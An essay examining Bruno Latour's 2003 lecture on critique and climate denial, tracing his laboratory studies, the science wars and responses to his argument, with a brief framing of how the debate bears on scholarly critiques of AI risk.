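# Bruno Latour's turn away from debunking after climate denial, and what it implies for critiques of AI risk

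## Background: the construction of facts and the climate dispute around 2003

Bruno Latour (1947–2022) was a French philosopher, anthropologist and sociologist who helped found science studies (also called science and technology studies, or STS), the social study of how people make science and technology. Its scholars watch researchers at work, trace who cites whom, and ask how scientific communities reach agreement. On 7 April 2003, after more than twenty-five years of such work, Latour gave a lecture at Stanford University about what had gone wrong with critique, the scholarly practice of exposing what lies behind accepted beliefs. He opened with the example of climate denial, the rejection of the well-supported finding that human emissions are warming the planet, and raised the possibility that scholars like him had supplied the deniers with arguments. In the printed version, *Why Has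 Critique Run out of Steam* (2004), he asked whether he had been wrong to take part in inventing science studies.

Latour came from a family of Burgundy winemakers, trained as a philosopher and took a doctorate at the University of Tours in 1975. He did his first fieldwork in Ivory Coast, where a French research institute wanted to know why Black executives had trouble adapting to industrial life. White teachers at the technical schools complained that their pupils could not "see in three dimensions". Latour traced the problem to the curriculum, which was copied from France and put engineering drawing before any practical work on engines. Most of the boys came from country districts and had never handled an engine. If the order of lessons could explain a supposed difference between minds, the supposed gulf between scientific and prescientific thinking might also look different to someone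 who studied first-rate scientists with the same field methods.

In October 1975 Latour began a two-year stay in the laboratory of the hormone researcher Roger Guillemin at the Salk Institute in California, knowing no science and speaking poor English. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, described the place roughly as an ethnographer would describe a village. (Steve Woolgar, the co-author, is a British sociologist.)

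### How TRF became a fact

To an outsider, the laboratory mostly produced papers, which cost about $60,000 each in 1975. Latour could not follow their content, so he sorted their sentences by a grammatical feature, the number of qualifiers around the central assertion. These qualifiers, which Latour and Woolgar call "modalities," are remarks about a statement, such as who reported it, when, or how good the evidence is.

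| Type | Form of the statement | Where it usually occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture | The end of a paper, or private talk |
| 2 | A claim, with remarks on how strong or weak the evidence is | Drafts and research papers |
| 3 | An assertion with a source or a report attached ("the structure was reported to be X") | Review articles |
| 4 | A bare assertion ("the structure is X") | Textbooks |
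| 5 | Nothing explicit, because everyone already assumes it | Background knowledge at the bench |

Researchers try to move their own statements down this table, and rivals try to push them back up. The scheme is rough, as its inventors admit, because a citation can either weaken a statement by reminding readers that somebody had to claim it or strengthen it by giving it support.

Their main example is TRF, thyrotropin-releasing factor, a substance the brain uses to make the pituitary gland release the hormone that drives the thyroid. In 1962 researchers agreed that the brain controlled this release. Many suspected an undiscovered substance, though some thought known hormones could be responsible. Guillemin decided to determine the chemical structure, and in 1963 he published fourteen criteria that any claim to a new releasing factor would have to meet. Few competitors could afford the equipment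 this required. At that point, his group's evidence was a gap between two curves, one showing how a biological test responded to a control and the other how it responded to purified brain extract. The group wrote cautiously of a "fraction with TRF-like activity", a label that began to gain acceptance as the gap kept reappearing.

Then the work stalled. Everyone had assumed that TRF was a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, so certain enzymes should have destroyed its activity. None of the enzymes that Guillemin's group tried did so, and in 1966 the group suggested that TRF might not be a simple peptide. Andrew Schally, who led the rival group, had by then found three amino acids in his own material, in equal proportions, but they made up only 30% of its weight. Schally trusted Guillemin's suggestion over his own analysis. He ordered synthetic compounds with the three amino acids in every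 possible sequence, found that none had any effect, and concluded that the unidentified 70% was essential.

In January 1969 the American funding agency called the field's researchers to a meeting in Tucson and threatened to withdraw its money. There Guillemin's chemist, Burgus, reported on one milligram of much purer material, obtained from years of processing animal brains. The same three amino acids now made up 80% of the weight. Burgus then tested the synthetic chains again and, like Schally, saw no activity. This time the group inferred that one end of the chain needed a chemical modification, and once they made it, exactly one of the six possible sequences worked.

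Researchers still had to show that natural TRF was identical to the synthetic compound. In July 1969 Guillemin's group compared a further modified version with the natural extract, treated slight differences as significant, and reported that TRF was *not* Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 (chemists' shorthand for the modified chain). Schally's group asserted that it was in a paper submitted in September. Around the same time Burgus managed to get the natural sample into a mass spectrometer, which gives information about structure at the level of atoms, and obtained a spectrum that nobody in the field could read as significantly different from the synthetic one. By November researchers had stopped writing that TRF was "like" or "similar to" Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2 and wrote that it *was* that compound.

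After that, laboratories that had never followed the dispute ordered TRF from chemical companies and used it as a tool, and within about five years its discoverers' names no longer mattered to them. Latour and Woolgar describe the last step as a splitting followed by an inversion. At first there is only a disputed statement. Once the dispute ends, people distinguish the statement from the object it describes. Then they treat the object as the reason anyone made the statement, as though TRF had been there all along and the eight years had been spent searching for it.

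### Two claims that the word "construction" can carry

Constructivism is the view that people make scientific facts through instruments, institutions, persuasion and negotiation. Constructivists disagree about whether this limits the truth of the facts. In a modest version, facts take work, and nobody would have been entitled to say what TRF is without the money, the millions of brain fragments and the mass spectrometer. In a much stronger version, nature plays no part in settling what becomes a fact.

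*Laboratory Life* contains sentences that support each reading. It says that calling TRF constructed does not deny its solidity, and adds, "We do not wish to say that facts do not exist". But it also says that TRF "is identical with perceived differences between curves", and that "out-there-ness" is a consequence of scientific work "rather than its cause". It defends this last claim as a methodological precaution, on the grounds that nobody can settle an ongoing dispute by appealing to reality when the dispute is about what reality is like.

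That seems right as advice to an observer, but it does not establish the stronger claim. Burgus could not cite the structure of TRF as evidence before knowing it, but the structure could still have helped determine which compounds worked and which spectra matched. Latour and Woolgar can point out that Schally and Burgus drew different conclusions from the same negative result with the synthetic chains, so the result alone did not settle the matter. That is true, but one thing that had changed in between was a measurement, which went from 30% to 80%.

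Readers disagree about which claim the book makes. The philosophical critique *Latour's Prosaic Science* counts Latour among the "anti-realists", who think that facts are our own product. In *Do You Believe in Reality*, Latour said he was astonished that a colleague could ask him that question. He thought science studies had "added reality to science" by replacing the philosophers' bloodless scientists with people immersed in their instruments. In 1986 the authors dropped the word "social" from the original subtitle, *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*, because they reasoned that if every interaction is social, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

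### The strong programme and the symmetry rule

A second source of constructivist ideas was the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh, where David Bloor, Barry Barnes and Steven Shapin began by teaching science students about science and society. In the 1970s they developed an approach to scientific knowledge that Bloor named the strong programme. Despite its name, it does not include the stronger version of constructivism.

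*Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* (Freedman, 2005) lists the programme's four tenets as causality, impartiality, symmetry and reflexivity. Causality means that the sociologist looks for the causes of beliefs, and impartiality means doing so for true and false, rational and irrational beliefs alike. Symmetry requires the same kinds of cause to be used in explaining both. Reflexivity applies the method to sociology itself. Bloor and Barnes were arguing against a division of labour in which sociologists explained only the failures, such as phrenology, while the successes were thought to need no explanation beyond the evidence for them.

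The TRF case shows why the rule is useful. A Japanese researcher, Schibuzawa, claimed to have isolated TRF before Guillemin's group did. Colleagues rejected the claim and Schibuzawa left research, but by Latour and Woolgar's account, most of it, though not the amino acid composition, turned out to be right ten years later. A historian therefore could not explain the rejection by saying that the claim was false.

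Symmetry requires equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, and so presupposes that some are true and others false. Critics often take it to mean that all beliefs are equally valid, a reading Bloor called a "fantasy construction" in *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007). Bloor accepted relativism, the denial that any knowledge is absolute, but rejected idealism, which gives the material world little or no role. He said his colleague Harry Collins came closer to idealism, though only as a rule of method, by comparing science to seeing pictures in a fire.

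Summaries of the field have not always kept that distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) reports that Barnes, Shapin and Collins held that scientific judgment was "determined by social factors" such as professional interests and political ideologies. It also reports that philosophers saw this as undermining trust in science. Bloor insisted that the strong programme never denied the influence of evidence.

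Freedman raises a more precise difficulty while accepting Bloor's relativism. Even if standards of rationality are entirely social, a person who believes something after checking it against those standards differs from one who believes it out of a grudge or under the influence of a drug. An explanation that assigns both beliefs the "same type" of cause omits this difference, which matters because meeting the local standard is sometimes the only reason anyone holds a belief. This looks like a gap in the symmetry rule as its founders stated it, since they never said how to sort causes into types.

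### The science wars

During the 1990s these arguments moved from specialist journals into a public quarrel, mostly American, known as the science wars. It began in 1994 with *Higher Superstition*, in which the biologist Paul Gross and the mathematician Norman Levitt accused left-wing academics of attacking science without understanding it. Latour was one of their targets. They imagined colleagues in a windowless room who disagree about whether it is raining, then go outside and find puddles. On Latour's principles, they argued, the rain would be a social construction. The example counts against the claim that nature plays no part. It has less force against the modest claim, because nobody could check for TRF just by looking, and researchers had to rely on a series of instruments that people first had to build, pay for and learn to trust.

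The physicist Alan Sokal submitted an article to *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, arguing that quantum gravity is a social and linguistic construct. The editors printed it in 1996, in a special issue on the science wars. Sokal then revealed that it was a parody that included deliberate nonsense, written to see whether they would publish something that flattered their politics. The hoax exposed one journal's editorial standards but did not test any laboratory study, a distinction that readers of the press coverage could easily miss. Bloor tried to keep out of the fight. He told Briatte that it had been "a scandalous waste of everybody's time", and was annoyed with Latour for giving the attackers their excuse.

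### Climate science and American politics in early 2003

By the time of the Stanford lecture, the main finding of climate science was firm, though still worded with qualifiers. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, had concluded that most of the warming of the previous fifty years was "likely" due to greenhouse gases, meaning a probability of roughly two in three or better. Its projections for warming by 2100 ran from 1.4 to 5.8 °C, which left plenty to dispute, mostly how much and how fast temperatures would rise.

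In March 2001 President George W. Bush came out against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialised countries. He cited its cost, its exemptions for developing countries and the incomplete state of the science. In January 2003 Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to cap US greenhouse gas emissions, which the Senate voted down that October.

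Between those two dates, on 15 March, a *New York Times* editorial quoted advice from the Republican strategist Frank Luntz, who conceded that the scientific debate was "closing against us" but recommended stressing the lack of scientific certainty. On 8 April, the day after the lecture, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial said there was no scientific consensus that greenhouse gases caused the warming. Latour quotes both editorials in the essay. In the terms of *Laboratory Life*, Luntz was proposing to restore qualifiers to a statement that had nearly lost them.

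### Why the episode bears on AI risk

Some researchers think that advanced AI poses an existential risk, chiefly because people might lose control of it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm on that scale. Many people who work in the field or fund it belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Some scholars now describe AI risk as a social construction and trace it to this movement, its donors and its ideas about the future. Investors and officials who oppose AI regulation also point to the origins of the warnings and the interests behind them. Scholars of AI risk therefore face the question Latour raised in 2003 of whether their account of how people came to believe in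 a danger gives others a reason to ignore it, and whether it should.

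## How Latour thought debunking worked, and why it worried him

### The warning signs

Latour spoke at Stanford less than three weeks after the American invasion of Iraq began, and he started by talking about war. He said that generals are always ready for the previous war. He feared that scholars were likewise still training students to fight excessive trust in authority after the danger had moved elsewhere. He modestly described his evidence as "tiny cues, nagging doubts, disturbing telltale signs".

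Latour first recognised his own theme in the editorial that quoted Luntz's advice to keep stressing scientific uncertainty about global warming. He had spent years showing the "lack of scientific certainty" in the making of facts. He wanted to free the public from what he called matters of fact, which are facts that people present as settled without mentioning the work that produced them. Critics like him had learned to look for the prejudice behind apparently objective statements. Now, he thought, they might have to show people the sound finding behind what looked like prejudice.

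Most of the other signs came from the aftermath of 11 September 2001. The French philosopher Jean Baudrillard had published a book claiming, in Latour's summary, that the Twin Towers fell under their own weight, undermined by the nihilism of capitalism. Another French author, Thierry Meyssan, had a bestseller claiming that no plane had hit the Pentagon. Latour called this "instant revisionism" because deniers used to arrive decades after historians had established an event, and now they arrived before the smoke had cleared. A neighbour in his village in central France looked down on him as hopelessly naive, much as professors had once looked down on villagers, for believing that terrorists had attacked the United States. The neighbour thought it was obvious that the Mossad and the CIA had done it.

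Latour gave a few more examples. People were making a business of denying the Moon landings. The literary scholar Stanley Fish had tried to defend science studies by comparing the laws of physics to the rules of baseball. The Pentagon's research agency had given a surveillance programme a Latin motto meaning "knowledge is power". This reminded Latour of Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian who studied how prisons, asylums and schools gain knowledge of people by controlling them. Latour wondered, presumably as a joke, whether the head of homeland security now read Foucault in bed.

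Latour's examples are an odd mix. Luntz was giving tactical advice, whereas the neighbour seems to have sincerely believed a false story. Baudrillard was a celebrated critic, so his book might show critique going wrong, but it cannot show outsiders borrowing it. Latour also gives no indication that Luntz or the neighbour had learned anything from a scholar. Sassower (2022), in *Why Does Latour the Postmodern Critic Still Matter?*, thinks the attack on Baudrillard is fair only if "social construction" means complete fabrication. If it means more than that, he argues, the attack was unfair and helped the people Latour was denouncing.

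### The likeness to conspiracy theory

"Let me be mean for a second," Latour wrote, before asking what really separates conspiracy theorists from a "popularized, that is a teachable version of social critique". He meant the kind of critique a student might pick up from reading Pierre Bourdieu too quickly. Bourdieu (1930–2002) was a French sociologist who explained people's tastes and choices largely by the social position they grew up in and their competition for standing in fields such as art or the university.

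Latour argued that academic critics and conspiracy theorists follow the same sequence. They first distrust whatever people say, because they think people live under an illusion about their real motives. When asked what is really going on, they name something powerful and hidden that acts constantly and always in the same direction. Academics name society, discourse, power or capitalism, while conspiracy theorists prefer "a miserable bunch of greedy people with dark intents". Latour granted that conspiracy theories were an "absurd deformation" of scholarly argument, but he found the structure "troublingly similar". He also recognised the conspiracy theorists' fussy demands for proof from academic critique.

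Latour gives the theoretical objection behind the insult in a footnote. He says critics treat society as an existing cause, when it may be one of the results they should be explaining. He credits the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde with this point. Someone who says that "society" made people believe a thing still has to find out who persuaded whom, and how. Latour's comparison begins to have some force if critics have their answer before they look, and he makes this complaint about serious social explanations as well as popular ones.

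Latour suggests several ways scholarly critique might have reached people like his neighbour, without settling on one. Smugglers may have carried the critics' weapons over a border, still stamped "Made in Criticalland". Or the critics were like mad scientists who let a virus out of the laboratory. Perhaps critique shrank as computers did, so that anyone can now have for nothing what took Nietzsche great effort. Or capitalism absorbs whatever criticism its opponents make, as the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello had argued. It matters which is right, because critics who resembled the scientists were negligent, but if capitalism can absorb any criticism, more care would not have helped. In every version, critique passed from the universities to the public, but Latour never traces how.

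### What Latour took back

Latour asked many questions about his own part and answered few, so they are easy to misreport. He wrote that he had not exactly aimed to fool the public about a settled argument, then added, "or did I?" He asked whether it was enough for scholars to say that "we did not really mean what we said", and whether they should apologise. He also asked why he found it so painful to state flatly that the planet is warming, whatever anyone would prefer.

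Latour says he is "not trying to reverse course", to regret what he has done or to "swear that I will never be a constructivist any more". He compares himself to an officer who regularly checks whether the army's equipment still suits the threats it faces. The officer may replace all of it without admitting that it was wrong for the last war.

Latour does admit one mistake of his own. He had believed that the only effective way to criticise a matter of fact was to move away from it, towards the conditions that made it possible. In doing so he had accepted the usual idea of what a fact is. He now wanted critics to move closer and study "matters of concern", his term for the same facts shown with the people, instruments and disputes that hold them in place. He still thought facts could be disputed, and says in an abstract on his website that critics who took this approach might offer public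 proofs "even though facts are no longer indisputable".

*Harper's Magazine* reprinted the essay in April 2004, and some readers took it for a confession. The American journalist Chris Mooney, in *The Science Wars Are Over, Long Live the Science Wars*, wrote that Latour "flagellates himself" and should stop feeling guilty. Mooney thought that founding science studies had not been wrong, and that Latour and his colleagues should now use its tools to defend science against political attack. After Latour's death in 2022, Compact's *How Critical Theory Learned to Trust the Science* described the essay as "in effect a self-disavowal". Latour's own words count against that description, though a reader might fairly reply that a constructivist who tells critics to stop debunking has given up much of what outsiders thought constructivism was for.

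### The two steps of debunking

Latour then tries to explain what critics do when they debunk a belief, which means discrediting it by exposing the interests or social forces behind it. He estimates, without having counted, that two moves cover "90 percent of the contemporary critical scene".

He calls the first the fairy position. Believers say that some object acts on them, as when their god commands them or a poem moves them. The critic replies that the object does nothing and is only a blank screen onto which the believers project their own wishes, or society projects its power. Latour calls this move antifetishism. A fetish is an object whose worshippers credit it with powers that they themselves have given it.

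In the second move, from the fact position, the critic turns to the believers themselves and argues that they imagine they are free, while forces they know nothing about determine what they do. The forces can be economic structures, class, race, gender or genes, depending on the critic's training. The critic treats these forces as indisputable and does not ask how researchers established them.

Wine is a good example, though Latour does not use it. Suppose a man spends more than he should on old Burgundy and says that the wine compels him because of the slope, the soil and the year. The critic first tells him that the wine is only fermented grape juice, onto which buyers project their wish to be people of taste. The man accepts this and is even a little flattered, because if he is the one who makes the wine great, he has a sort of creative power and could have made beer great instead. The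 critic then takes that power away too, telling him that he could never have chosen beer because his upbringing in a professional family formed his palate, and that he buys Burgundy to set himself apart from people who cannot.

The critic has now defeated the man twice, with two inconsistent arguments. In the first, people have all the power and the object has none, so if the man credits the wine, the critic can reply that he is projecting. In the second, people have no power and a different set of objects (class, upbringing) has all of it, so if he credits himself, the critic can reply that he is conditioned. Latour tells the critic, "You are always right!" and compares the feeling of always being right to a euphoric drug.

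To keep this up, the critic needs two lists of objects and must never move anything between them. Religion, art, popular culture and politics usually go on the list of projections. The list of causes holds whichever science the critic believes in, such as sociology, economics or genetics. Suppose the Burgundy buyer asked whether class might be a projection too, a pattern that sociologists see in their surveys because they expect to find domination everywhere. The critic would have to explain how researchers drew their samples and sorted the answers, and why the pattern survived. That would be a good reply, but the buyer could then ask the critic to examine the soil and the vintage just as patiently, which would make the first step harder.

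Latour adds a third attitude, a healthy realism that critics reserve for what they love. A critic may go home and open a decent bottle of wine without wondering whether its quality is only a projection. Latour says nobody would accept the two-step treatment for the things they care about, and he lists the God he prayed to and the colon cancer he was fighting among his own.

Each of the critic's two claims might be true. Some buyers do pay for the label, and upbringing surely affects taste. A sociologist could test both claims on the same man and find that each explains part of his behaviour. So Latour has not shown that either kind of explanation is mistaken. His complaint applies to critics who exempt their own causes from the questions they ask about everyone else's, or who have an answer ready for whatever the believer says.

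He thought his own field had escaped the habit because scientific facts fit on neither list. Scholars in the field believed in these facts too firmly to call them fetishes, but they had also watched researchers construct them, so they could not call them indisputable. A critic can try the first step on UFOs, he wrote, but not on neurotransmitters or gravitation. A critic who uses genes to explain aggression will find that harder to do after bringing in geneticists' own disagreements. From this, Latour concluded that gods and works of art had never been blank screens either.

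Latour is rather kind to science studies in this history. He says it would be a mistake to believe that "we too have given a social explanation of scientific facts", although he admits that "at first we tried". Yet earlier in the essay he asks what "we" were after in showing "the social construction of scientific facts", which was the original subtitle of *Laboratory Life*. Sassower notices that Latour includes himself among the critics when he is examining his own conscience but not when he is assigning blame. In the 1970s, the Edinburgh sociologists had already adopted a tenet of reflexivity, which ruled out keeping two lists.

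### Does a shared form make critics responsible?

Plenty of respectable inquiry has the form that worried Latour. Susen (2021), in *Mysteries, Conspiracies, and Inquiries*, discusses Boltanski's later work, in which conspiracy theorists, detective novelists and suspicious sociologists all set an official surface reality against a hidden one that is supposed to be more real. Susen points out that natural scientists also look beneath everyday appearances. The London doctor John Snow did so in the 1850s when he told people that cholera came from something invisible in their drinking water, and he doesn't deserve blame for that. Susen thinks social scientists set themselves apart by precise terms, rigorous methods and empirical support, which readers can only check case by case.

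Venugopal (2025), in *What is the difference between critical and conspiracy theories?*, looked for a firmer line between the two and found none. Scholars have defined a conspiracy theory as an explanation that appeals to powerful people who conceal their role, and he observes that this definition covers much left-wing social theory. He also cites a 2023 survey in which 41% of Americans agreed that a single group of people secretly controls events and rules the world. He suggests that a Marxist or a feminist could agree too, but this is a bit of a stretch, since neither a class nor a sex is a group that meets in secret. The philosopher Karl Popper had made the same charge long before Latour. He thought that people who no longer believed Homer's gods had plotted the Trojan War had replaced them with "sinister pressure groups", such as the capitalists, the imperialists and the Learned Elders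 of Zion, the imaginary plotters of an antisemitic forgery.

Venugopal's main case is Giorgio Agamben, an Italian philosopher whom critical scholars admired for his work on emergency powers. On 26 February 2020 Agamben published a short article called "The invention of an epidemic". He argued that the measures against Covid-19 in northern Italy were unwarranted, and that governments had found an ideal replacement for terrorism, which no longer served as an excuse for emergency rule. In April he alleged a massive campaign to falsify the truth. Many of his peers, including his own English translator, called him a paranoid conspiracy theorist. Venugopal concludes that Agamben had crossed a political line between left and right, and that plausibility had little to do with it. That seems too strong. People could reasonably argue over Agamben's prediction that governments would keep their new powers,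 but the epidemic was real, and people could find that out without a general theory of conspiracy theories.

The anthropologist Didier Fassin argues in *Permanencia de la crítica* (2017) that Latour gives social scientists both too much blame and too much credit. Historians have found denial and rumours of plots as far back as the archives go, well before social science existed. It would be hard to blame Kant's praise of independent thinking for the rumours that spread during the cholera epidemic of 1830. Fassin's examples show that such beliefs can flourish without critics, but they don't show whether critics supplied some of the newer ones with a vocabulary. That depends on who read what, so comparing the form of these beliefs with the form of critique cannot settle it.

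Fassin also asks whether misuse would be a reason to stop. He contrasts Latour with Edward Said, the literary scholar who criticised Western ideas about the Middle East and Asia in *Orientalism*. When opponents accused Said of defending Islamic fundamentalism, he explained his argument again and stood by it. Fassin says Latour disowned his, but he overlooks Latour's statement that he was not reversing course.

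Fassin draws a better argument from six years of research on AIDS in South Africa. In the early 2000s about one in four adults there, nearly five million people, had the virus. The president and part of the government, including two successive health ministers, doubted that a virus could explain the epidemic and pointed to poverty instead. They also doubted that antiretroviral drugs helped patients, and accused the drug industry, the white elite and the West of malicious intentions. Surveys repeatedly found that most Black South Africans shared such views. When Fassin tried to explain why, audiences suspected him of being a denialist himself, so he started opening his talks by declaring that he believed in HIV, although nobody had ever asked whether he believed in witchcraft when he studied it in Senegal.

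The denialists were wrong about the virus and the drugs. But the official account, which considered only the virus and individual sexual behaviour, could not explain why the disease had spread so fast or why it hit poor Black people in the townships so hard. Infection rates were extremely high around the mines, where companies housed half a million men in single-sex barracks, near bars that drew impoverished women from the countryside. A researcher who refused to use power and society as explanations would have missed this. For Fassin, critical thinking meant considering the biology and the social conditions together, and the mines are good evidence that this can be done.

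### Does the portrait fit real critics?

Latour does not quote a single critic performing the two steps. Flatscher and Seitz (2020), in *Latour, Foucault, and Post-Truth*, emphasize this and argue that he does exactly what he complains of, reducing a varied field full of disagreement to one simple object so that he can debunk it. Their counterexample is Foucault, who wrote that studying how madness or crime became a problem is "not a way of denying the reality of such phenomena". Foucault also refused to look for a doer behind the deed, so his explanations bear little resemblance to a story about the CIA. The counterexample is a good answer to the charge that critics treat things as projections. It is a weaker answer to Latour's worry about automatic explanation, because a critic can find a form of power that nobody owns in every case, just as reliably as a conspiracy theorist can find a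 secret service.

Haker and Otterspeer (2020) reply that Latour aims at a "too quick reading" of Bourdieu, which is hardly an argument against Bourdieu and might be fixed by better sociology classes. They also doubt that the same people jump between the two positions. In disputes over Covid-19 and digital technology in schools, they see technocratic scientists and politicians insisting on facts, and conspiracy-minded movements spreading half-truths. These are separate groups making opposite errors, and a critic needs to be able to answer both. That may well describe public life, but Latour was describing the habits of academics, and he could be right about those too.

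Scholars disagree about whether Bourdieu fits Latour's description of the critic. The German sociologist Reiner Keller, in *Has Critique Run Out of Steam?*, defends critical research against Latour, yet the Bourdieu he describes looks a lot like Latour's critic. Bourdieu called his work "socio-analysis", after psychoanalysis, and claimed to reveal hidden forces that drive social life. He placed it above other social science because it also examined the standpoint of the social scientists. Bourdieu clearly did examine his own discipline, which Latour says critics fail to do, but he also used that examination to place himself above everyone else. Caniglia, in *Mettere alla prova la sociologia pragmatica*, goes further than Latour and calls "conspirationism" typical of Bourdieu's sociology.

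Keller works in discourse research, which studies how people establish what counts as real through language and institutions. Some of this research does unmask its subjects. Critical discourse analysis, for example, might reveal that a politician who claims to speak for the people speaks for the ruling capitalist class. Keller is also impatient with scholars who borrow Foucault's terms and end every study by discovering "neoliberal governmentality", roughly the government of people on market principles. He says they are sorting things into categories they already had, which surprises no one. Keller's criticism here is close to Latour's, although Keller defends critique and Latour attacks it.

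They differ over the remedy. Keller takes Latour to be saying that everyone already knows facts and institutions could have been otherwise, so scholars gain nothing by showing it again. But this general knowledge doesn't explain how a particular arrangement came about, who had the money and standing to produce evidence for it, or who had no say. Keller mentions *Asylums* (1961), Erving Goffman's study of life inside a psychiatric institution, as research that had far-reaching critical effects without being labelled "critical". He thinks Latour needs such work as much as anyone. Without it, he writes, matters of concern are "like the white rabbit springing out of the magician's hat". Another defence of sociology, *What has become of critique?*, similarly argues that critical sociologists can learn precision from actor-network theory, Latour's method of tracing the connections between people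 and things, but that Latour was too hasty in giving up critique for value-neutral description.

Keller's demand for research that can surprise the researcher is probably the best protection against the habit Latour described. Suppose the Burgundy buyer has two brothers who grew up in the same house and drink only beer. A sociologist who interviewed them would have to reconsider how much upbringing explains. A critic using the two steps would say the brothers drink beer to show they are above that sort of snobbery, and would again treat the evidence as confirmation.

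## Matters of concern: what Latour proposed instead

Latour wanted critics to write about facts in ways that made readers trust those facts more, and he knew that his own books had often done the opposite. Whenever he and his colleagues reconnected a scientific object with the people and instruments around it, he wrote, they seemed to weaken its claim to reality. He compared this to a clumsy waiter setting plates on a slanted table, where every one slides off. He spent much of the essay trying to work out why this happened and what a critic could do about it.

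### Things as gatherings

Latour's proposal begins with the word "thing". In many European languages, the word for an ordinary object has an old connection with an assembly where people settled disputes. Iceland's parliament is still called the Althing. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger built a theory on this etymology. For Heidegger, a handmade jug is a thing because it gathers around it a world of earth and sky, divinities and mortals, whereas a factory-made can of Coke is only an object. Latour keeps the idea of gathering but attributes the division between things and objects to "the crassest of prejudices". He wants to describe the products of science and industry with the care that Heidegger reserved for the jug.

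Latour also gives a good example, which matters because the history of a word proves nothing about objects. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Until then the public had taken the shuttle for granted as a perfectly understood machine. Now thousands of people searched for its debris in mud and rain so that investigators could collect it in a huge hall as evidence. The shuttle had gone from an object to a thing in the old sense, with people assembled around it to settle what had happened.

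The official investigators published their report that August, after Latour's lecture, and their findings fit his argument. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during the launch. When the investigators fired a similar piece at a wing panel, it punched a large hole. But they also blamed managers who had grown used to foam strikes and had not pursued engineers' requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and they described years of pressure on budgets and schedules. The shuttle had depended on these managers and budgets all along, while nobody outside was paying attention. A description of the shuttle that includes them treats it as what Latour calls a matter of concern. Including them doesn't make the hole in the wing less real, and an engineer who knows about them has a better chance of preventing another.

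On another television channel that same week, Latour watched the United Nations debate an attack on Iraq. He saw this as the reverse process, an attempt to turn a crowd of diplomats, opinions and disputed proofs into one object, a decision to go to war. He noticed "much puzzlement" about what kind of proof to give and how accurate it had to be.

### Why the table slants

Latour takes his diagnosis from Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947), a British mathematician and philosopher who complained that modern thinkers had split nature in two. They separated the molecules and electric waves that physicists describe from the red glow that someone sees at sunset, which they treated as something the mind had added. Whitehead thought the glow belonged to nature as much as the waves did. Latour warns that adding a layer of human meaning to the bare physical world can't repair the split, because the two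 layers stay separate.

If readers already divide the world this way, a writer who mentions the researchers behind a fact, including their quarrels and funding, seems to move the fact to the human side. Readers then conclude that the fact is less solid. Latour thinks they have confused what exists with how anyone knows it.

Stamenkovic's very hostile article *The contradictions and dangers of Bruno Latour's conception of climate science* (2019) quotes a passage that shows what Latour was hoping for. In *Facing Gaia* (2015), Latour calls the record concentration of carbon dioxide in the air a secure observation, won with great difficulty thanks to "Keeling's obstinacy". Charles David Keeling was an American chemist who began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano in 1958 and spent much of his career defending the money for it. A reader who learns how long he kept his instruments running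 and calibrated has more reason to trust the number, because this history shows that he was careful. If it had shown that he was careless, readers would have had reason to doubt the number, so a critic who describes how people made a fact can't promise in advance to strengthen it.

### The critic who assembles

Latour adds a third position, the fair position, to the fact and fairy positions. The critic, he writes, is "not the one who debunks, but the one who assembles", and offers believers places to meet instead of undermining their beliefs. Latour also argues that if something is constructed, it is fragile and needs care, whereas a debunker would infer that it is less real than it looked. A bridge, for example, is no less real because engineers built it, and the people who maintain it usually know the most about how it could fail.

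Latour ends with what he calls "the most unlikely source", Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which asks whether machines can think. Latour loves how odd the paper is. Turing brings in God, extrasensory perception and the punishment of boys, and Latour says that even *Social Text* would now reject it as another hoax.

The passage Latour quotes concerns Ada Lovelace's objection, made in the 1840s, that a computing machine could do only what people told it to do. Turing imagined someone injecting an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to a pile of nuclear fuel. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance may keep growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds were "sub-critical",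 because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few minds are "super-critical" and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine that did the same.

Suppose each idea leads on average to *k* new ones. The first idea leads to *k* others, those lead to *k*², and so on, so the total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. If *k* is 0.5, the total is two ideas, including the first. If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten, and if *k* is 1 or more, it has no limit.

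Latour wants critics to get past that threshold and produce more ideas than they receive, because debunkers only take ideas away. He also treats Turing's remark that machines often took him by surprise as evidence that people do not master what they make, though Turing attributed the surprises largely to his own hurried calculations. Latour's picture of criticism is attractive, but it doesn't help critics tell good ideas from bad ones, such as the claim he heard from a neighbour that the Mossad and the CIA had carried out the attacks of 11 September.

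### Admitting new facts by due process

Latour has a procedure for separating good candidates from bad ones, but the essay only alludes to it. He writes that an object is "a fact that has not been assembled according to due process" and cites *Politics of Nature* (French 1999, English 2004) in a footnote. In that book he argues that Western politics has two houses, one where scientists speak for nature and nobody else may vote, and another where everyone else argues about values. Anyone who can claim to speak for nature can therefore cut an argument short.

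Latour would replace them with a single collective of humans and nonhumans, which he called the Parliament of Things. Spokespeople, usually scientists, would represent the nonhumans, and everyone would be free to doubt them, just as voters doubt politicians. In *Outline of a Parliament of Things*, Latour (2018) insisted that the parliament would only make official what already happens unofficially, as problems that mix science and politics pile up, and that he was not imposing an invention on the world.

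Philobiblon's *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature* reproduce part of the book's summary, in which Latour replaces the old division between facts and values with four requirements: perplexity and institution, taken from facts, and consultation and hierarchy, taken from values. In his essay, he mentions hormone treatment for menopause as one of the objects that have recently become things again, and it can illustrate how the requirements might work.

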